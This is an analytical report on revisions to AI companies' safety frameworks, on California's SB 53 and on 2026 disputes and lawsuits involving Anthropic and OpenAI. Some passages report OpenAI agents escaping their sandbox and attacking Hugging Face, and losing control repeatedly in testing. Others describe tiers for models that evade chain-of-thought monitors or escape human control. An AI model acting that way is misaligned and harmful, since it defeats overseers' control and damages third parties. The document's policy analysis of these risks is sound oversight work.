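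A company now reaches the threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects the rate of progress to double, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

The last condition excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. If research became harder and would have slowed to half its old speed, but AI tools kept it at the old speed, AI would be doubling the rate of progress compared with a world without it. Anthropic explains in version 3.4 that it excludes such cases because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

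Anthropic used to compare the rate of progress with that from 2018 to 2024. It now compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. If progress had already sped up for other reasons, such as more computing power, the new baseline would be higher and the threshold harder to reach.

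Anthropic made the novel weapons threshold harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. A model used to meet it by giving "significant" help to a dangerous team, but now has to substitute for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have needed to recruit. However, the weapon now only has to be capable of causing harm comparable to COVID-19, rather than far beyond it. In its changelog, Anthropic says that the revision will "better track the threat model of concern", but doesn't mention either effect.

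Anthropic renamed the sabotage domain "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" but left the wording of its threshold unchanged. A tracker that compared only the headings might have reported that one domain had been dropped and another added.

Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance received unredacted Risk Reports, and Anthropic noted that they could object if the public version hid too much. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to share the full text with only 200 employees, and it gives the rest a minimally redacted version. It listed the change and explained that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The reason is sensible, but the change weakens one of the few checks on redaction that don't depend on management.

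A direct comparison of versions 3.0 and 3.4 reveals two changes that are easy to miss in the changelog. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report. By version 3.4, Anthropic only had to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", and the word "separate" was gone. The changelog entry for version 3.1 describes the subject as "how we use internal feedback" and omits that the reviewers may no longer have to be independent of the drafters.

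The other change narrows the reporting rule for models that only staff use. Version 3.0 required a Risk Report to cover such a model if it posed significantly more risk than the public models in any of the four domains. Version 3.4 counts only misalignment and automated research. An internal model that was unusually good at designing pathogens could therefore stay out of the reports until its release. One argument for this is that outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, but a thief or a dishonest employee could. The changelog lists new coverage dates and a refined approach to updates on single models, but not the omission of weapons.

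### Crossing the research threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it had reached the Automated R&D threshold. Zinner (2026) found the statement by tracking changes to the prospectus, as trackers do with safety frameworks, and reported it in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author.

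The article compares three versions of one paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

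Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that the model itself hadn't met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This rule is sensible because evidence of faster progress arrives only after the research is done. But outsiders can't check the forecast because Anthropic didn't say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

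The decision followed a close judgement that summer about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to a private version, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

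Nobody could have derived the figure of 1.97 by comparing public documents. METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration, which is the sort of problem outside review is supposed to catch. Anthropic had not declared the threshold crossed in August, so the policy's mandatory review for highly capable models did not yet apply.

This gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Anthropic declared a threshold crossed based on a forecast, when it could have waited for more data, and the declaration was less burdensome under the new policy than it would have been under the old one. But the prospectus may also explain the declaration. A company that hides an important risk from investors can be sued, so the prospectus put Anthropic under pressure to disclose in a way the safety policy never had.

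The consequences were also much milder than they would have been in 2025. Under version 2.2, a model at the equivalent threshold needed security strong enough to stop theft by states, unless Anthropic used its exception. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has its list of plans instead of that requirement. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

### The November pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Outside the two situations involving competitors, the policy left such a pause to Anthropic's discretion, and since version 3.1 the company has said only that it would "strongly consider" one.

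The pause is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never stop without a promise to do so. However, it covers only general release, while the old promise also covered training. The danger at the Automated R&D threshold comes largely from what models do inside the company, which a pause in general release doesn't prevent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay with the announcement, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that developers need to slow down.

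Amodei also proposes laws that would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He describes the company's voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Two days later, none of these measures had led to a new version of the scaling policy.

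The Roadmap has changed faster than the policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that on 19 October Anthropic added a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. The 15 January deadline, like everything else on the Roadmap, is a goal that Anthropic can change.

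## Separate compliance frameworks and the 2026 complaint against OpenAI

Until the end of 2025, an AI developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. On 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, began requiring the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second framework to comply with the law and kept the older one as a voluntary policy. The Midas Project has since accused OpenAI twice of breaking the law, first over the older framework and then over the new one.

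### What the laws require

The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes SB 53 as the first law in the United States to regulate the developers of frontier models. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
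- review the framework at least once a year
- publish any materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification
- publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments made under the framework and their results

The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

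SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds and safeguards. Its main effect on revisions is that a company must justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. Many of the unlisted changes that trackers found in 2024 and 2025 might have broken such a rule. But the company makes the first judgement about which changes are material, and it can justify a change after making it, so trackers still need their own dated copies of the frameworks.

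Companies can choose to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation isn't on California's list. The code came out in July 2025, three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and it gave the company a reason to write about the subject again.

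The code also sets a standard of quality, which SB 53 does not. Signatories promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework (quoted in METR's 2025 template for companies), which the code defines as going beyond best practice. However, outsiders see less of the European documents, because signatories send the full framework to the EU's AI Office and may publish only a summary. A company could therefore change the full text without changing anything that a tracker can compare.

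New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

OpenAI had hoped to avoid separate state rules. In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not accept signing the code as sufficient, and OpenAI eventually wrote a single document for both California and Europe.

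### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices it already followed, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as the first example. It also wrote that developers would have to be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". Readers could reasonably have expected the scaling policy to become legally binding.

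In December, just before the law took effect, Anthropic instead published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said the framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control, and sets out tiers for judging a model's capabilities in these areas. It also describes how the company approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic wrote that much of the document came from its work under the scaling policy since 2023.

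The Midas Project objects that the legal document commits Anthropic to less than the voluntary one does. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. In her view, nobody can enforce Anthropic's detailed commitments, and the policy that can be enforced is vague.

The gap was widest in December 2025, when Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy still included a promise to pause if the company lacked the required safeguards. Version 3.0 narrowed the gap two months later by dropping that promise.

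Anthropic's compliance framework now covers more risk domains than its scaling policy. It includes cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, all of which were dropped from the scaling policy in version 3.0. A tracker who read only the scaling policy would conclude that Anthropic had stopped covering cyberattacks, when it had taken on a legal duty to assess them shortly before. That duty may partly explain the removal, for which Anthropic has given no reason.

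Making the scaling policy legally binding wouldn't have prevented the February rewrite. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification, and Anthropic explained its main change at length. A binding policy would have changed how the law treated breaches. In 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished some evaluations three days late. If it had made the same mistake in January 2026 under a binding policy, the attorney general could have sought a fine.

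A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep ambitious promises out of the binding document. Stein-Perlman had worried that public criticism would discourage companies from making promises that outsiders can check, and the risk of a fine discourages them more. Companies with a single framework have the same incentive. xAI kept its numerical limits when it revised its only framework to comply with SB 53, then deleted them six months later. It gave no reason for the deletion, which may have been unrelated to the law.

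Voluntary promises can also carry legal risk. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in its compliance framework. If Anthropic lied about following its voluntary scaling policy, it could be breaking the law.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI said that it applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to "specific regulatory obligations". The document states that it is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the framework that the European code requires.

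The table sets its risk domains beside those of the Preparedness Framework.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Part of the CBRN domain, but the tiers are written around biological and chemical threats |
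| AI self-improvement | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Part of loss of control, with no threshold of its own |
| Loss of control | Research Categories on related abilities, such as autonomous replication | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | A domain with no tiers |
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury for thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage |

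For cyber and biological risks, OpenAI mostly reused its existing risk levels. Tier 2 for weapons uses the same test as the High level, and Tier 3 for cyber has nearly the same wording as the Critical level. Tier 1 covers weaker models, such as one that offers little more than a search engine, much as the Low and Medium levels did before OpenAI removed them in 2025.

The much lower figure for severe harm probably makes little practical difference. A model that could help someone kill 60 people would pose a severe risk under the new definition, but OpenAI judges models against the tiers, and it took the upper tiers from a framework designed for disasters with thousands of victims.

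Loss of control has no direct counterpart in the Preparedness Framework. A Tier 1 model completes complex tasks less well than an expert and deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to. At Tier 2, a model works at about an expert's level and can reliably avoid detection, even when a monitor reads its chain of thought. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts, can work alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control.

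Each tier combines skill with stealth, so some models are hard to place. A model that programs as well as an expert but is bad at hiding what it does fits neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2 well. OpenAI says the tiers may "evolve substantially", apart from those for self-improvement, although none of the three descriptions mentions self-improvement.

The manipulation section is the weakest. OpenAI defines the risk broadly, as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. It says its approach is exploratory because the field is new, and that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but it doesn't define a tier. It also suggests that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

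OpenAI's claim that the field is too new is odd, because the company defined four levels of persuasion in 2023 and published ratings against them until early 2025. It could have adapted those levels, as it did with the cyber and weapons thresholds. Google DeepMind also calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, but it has at least set a threshold. Under the European code, signatories should define measurable tiers for each of the code's four named risks. OpenAI's section therefore appears to fall short, unless the full version it gives the AI Office contains tiers that the public summary leaves out.

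The rest of the document also gives OpenAI discretion. The company uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and doesn't list which safeguards each tier requires. It promises only not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The assessments cover released models and, "in some cases", models that only its staff use.

OpenAI's rules for changing its compliance framework are more specific than those in most voluntary frameworks. Its lawyers oversee updates. Material updates go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in Europe. OpenAI promises a changelog with reasons for every material update within 30 days, and a review at least once a year. If it keeps that promise, it should explain an edit like the one that removed most fine-tuned testing in 2025, but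 only if it considers the edit material.

The framework is a PDF linked from a short announcement. ConductAtlas was probably monitoring the announcement page when it raised its false alarm in August.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the word "ambiguous"

The first allegation predated this document and concerned the Preparedness Framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* called it the first launch the company was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High and applied the rating as a precaution.

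The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to protect against misalignment in models with dangerous cyber abilities, such as a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project argued that the High rating triggered this requirement, that OpenAI had released the model without meeting it, and that SB 53 had made it legally binding.

Nolan (2026) reported the allegation in Fortune on 10 February, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI replied that it was confident of its compliance. It said the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", and that the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It had given this explanation in the system card. Its tests and its internal Safety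 Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

Several critics denied that the wording was ambiguous, including Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 53, and, as Gallagher reports, Adler and Mowshowitz. But there is good evidence on OpenAI's side. When Version 2 came out in April 2025, Stein-Perlman, a critic of the company, found it unclear whether High cyber ability alone was enough to trigger these safeguards. He wrote this ten months before OpenAI had anything to gain from the ambiguity.

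His comment also hurts OpenAI's case, because it means the problem was public long before the launch. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing a model that depended on it. That seems right, since the clarification would have taken one sentence and critics could have objected to it in advance.

OpenAI's reading also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. The company admits that it has no definitive way to measure this, and it used proxy tests instead. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the system card, OpenAI advertised the new model for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong, because a long programming job with a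 user on hand isn't the same as running a cyberattack alone. But OpenAI was cautious only about cyber ability, where it treated the model as High without definitive evidence. For autonomy, it relied on imperfect tests to conclude that the model lacked the ability that would have triggered more safeguards.

OpenAI narrowed the rule's reach, or at least settled its meaning in its own favour, through a passage in a system card. The framework's text stayed the same, so comparing versions would not have revealed this. The Midas Project found the problem by reading the framework alongside the system card. It is unclear whether an interpretation like this counts as a material change that SB 53 would require OpenAI to justify.

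Fortune revised the story the day it appeared, changing the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, moving the company's denial higher up, and clarifying why OpenAI had added the passage to the system card. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The office appears to have announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

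The same safeguards came up again in July, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment protections for models used at large scale inside the company. Internal use is a separate reason for requiring the safeguards, so the episode didn't settle the February dispute, but it made going without them look much more dangerous.

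### Three models without tiers

When OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, its main duty under SB 53 shifted from the Preparedness Framework to the new document. A dispute over the Preparedness Framework's wording, like the one in February, would no longer concern the document that California requires OpenAI to follow. There is no evidence that OpenAI published the new framework for this reason. The new framework also soon led to a complaint.

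On 14 September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a new analysis by The Midas Project for Fortune. The group counted at least three violations in 2026, because OpenAI had assigned no risk tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards had no sections matching the four domains and didn't mention the tiers. Johnston said that companies were free to choose their rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

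OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This response doesn't explain the missing tiers. It also makes the newer document sound like a description of what OpenAI does elsewhere, but OpenAI had named that document as the framework it is legally required to follow.

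The omission is more serious in some domains than in others. For cyber, it is mostly a missing label. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 is defined in nearly the same words, so readers can work out Astra's tier. For manipulation, OpenAI couldn't have assigned a tier because it had never defined one. Forlini incorrectly describes tiers from one to three in every category. She also writes that OpenAI has committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the framework doesn't list safeguards by tier.

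The main gap is in loss of control, where no Preparedness Framework rating corresponds to the tiers, so a reader can't work out which tier Astra belongs in. Loss of control had also just caused OpenAI's worst public incident.

OpenAI has a partial defence in the wording of its framework. It promised to use tiers only where "appropriate and practicable", and never explicitly promised to publish a tier for each model. It also published some relevant evidence, reporting that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. However, this compares Astra with an earlier model rather than a threshold, and a model can behave better than its predecessor while still being capable enough to reach Tier 2.

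Other passages support The Midas Project's allegation. OpenAI wrote that models undergo tests before release to show whether they have reached a new tier, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports. SB 53 separately requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under its own tiers, it should have summarised the result. If it didn't assess Astra for this, it would have to argue that an assessment was inappropriate or impracticable, only two months after its models had attacked another company. The allegation is therefore fairly strong on this one domain, although no court or regulator has ruled on it.

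If the state counted one violation per model and imposed the maximum fine for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million, about 0.0004% of the company's value, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion. OpenAI could almost certainly have avoided the complaint by adding a few paragraphs to each system card.

### The state's lawsuit

California did sue OpenAI two months later, over the attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced a formal investigation in August. At the end of September he served a subpoena on the company while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He announced the lawsuit on 16 November.

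The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested such models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

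The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state alleges the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

The complaint's cover cites California's older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. But the older statutes suit this incident better. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. The law's reporting rule for a loss of control applies when someone dies or is injured, and neither happened. Also, the penalty under SB 53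 is a fine, while the state wants court orders that could change how OpenAI tests its models.

OpenAI's compliance framework wouldn't have helped much either. Most of its firm steps come before a model's release, which is too late for an experimental model that escapes during a test.

If the court in this lawsuit agrees that a company misled the public by promising safeguards it didn't apply, voluntary promises will carry legal risk even for companies that have a separate compliance document. Keeping two documents would then protect companies less, and they could respond by removing specific promises from their voluntary frameworks.

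### Weak rules or flexible ones

Gallagher argues that these laws have three gaps. They set few minimum standards for what a framework must contain, no independent party checks whether a company followed it, and nothing stops a company from weakening it. She thinks outside audits wouldn't be enough, because an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, since Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to comply with.

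She cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that scaling policies would be discarded "once they become inconvenient", because investors who pay for enormous training runs won't accept commitments that reduce their returns.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, views SB 53 more favourably. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the law's lack of detailed rules is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and he would rather have technologists lead.

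The history of the frameworks gives Ball considerable support. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for models that copy themselves, and all three later decided those thresholds were premature or too low. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated research several times and admits it is hard to make workable. If California had written the 2023 versions into law, companies might now be running tests that few experts still consider useful.

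But many of the problems in 2026 were not scientific. A legislator doesn't need to understand cyberattacks to require that a framework define at least one threshold for every risk it lists, or that a company publish each model's results against the company's own thresholds. The law could also require companies to publish their reasons for changing a framework before the changes take effect. Such rules would leave the technical choices with the companies, as Ball wants, and would have covered both OpenAI's empty manipulation section and its missing tiers.

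Ball's argument also doesn't excuse a company that breaks the rules it chose. If anything, letting companies write their own rules makes enforcement more important, because the law requires little beyond following them. California hasn't yet shown that it will enforce this part of SB 53.

Gallagher concedes that Ball is probably right about who should write the technical standards. Her alternative comes from financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the rules for American companies and a federal regulator oversees it. For AI, Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Neither the AI companies nor legislators would then write the standards, though private regulators that compete for clients might be tempted to be lenient.
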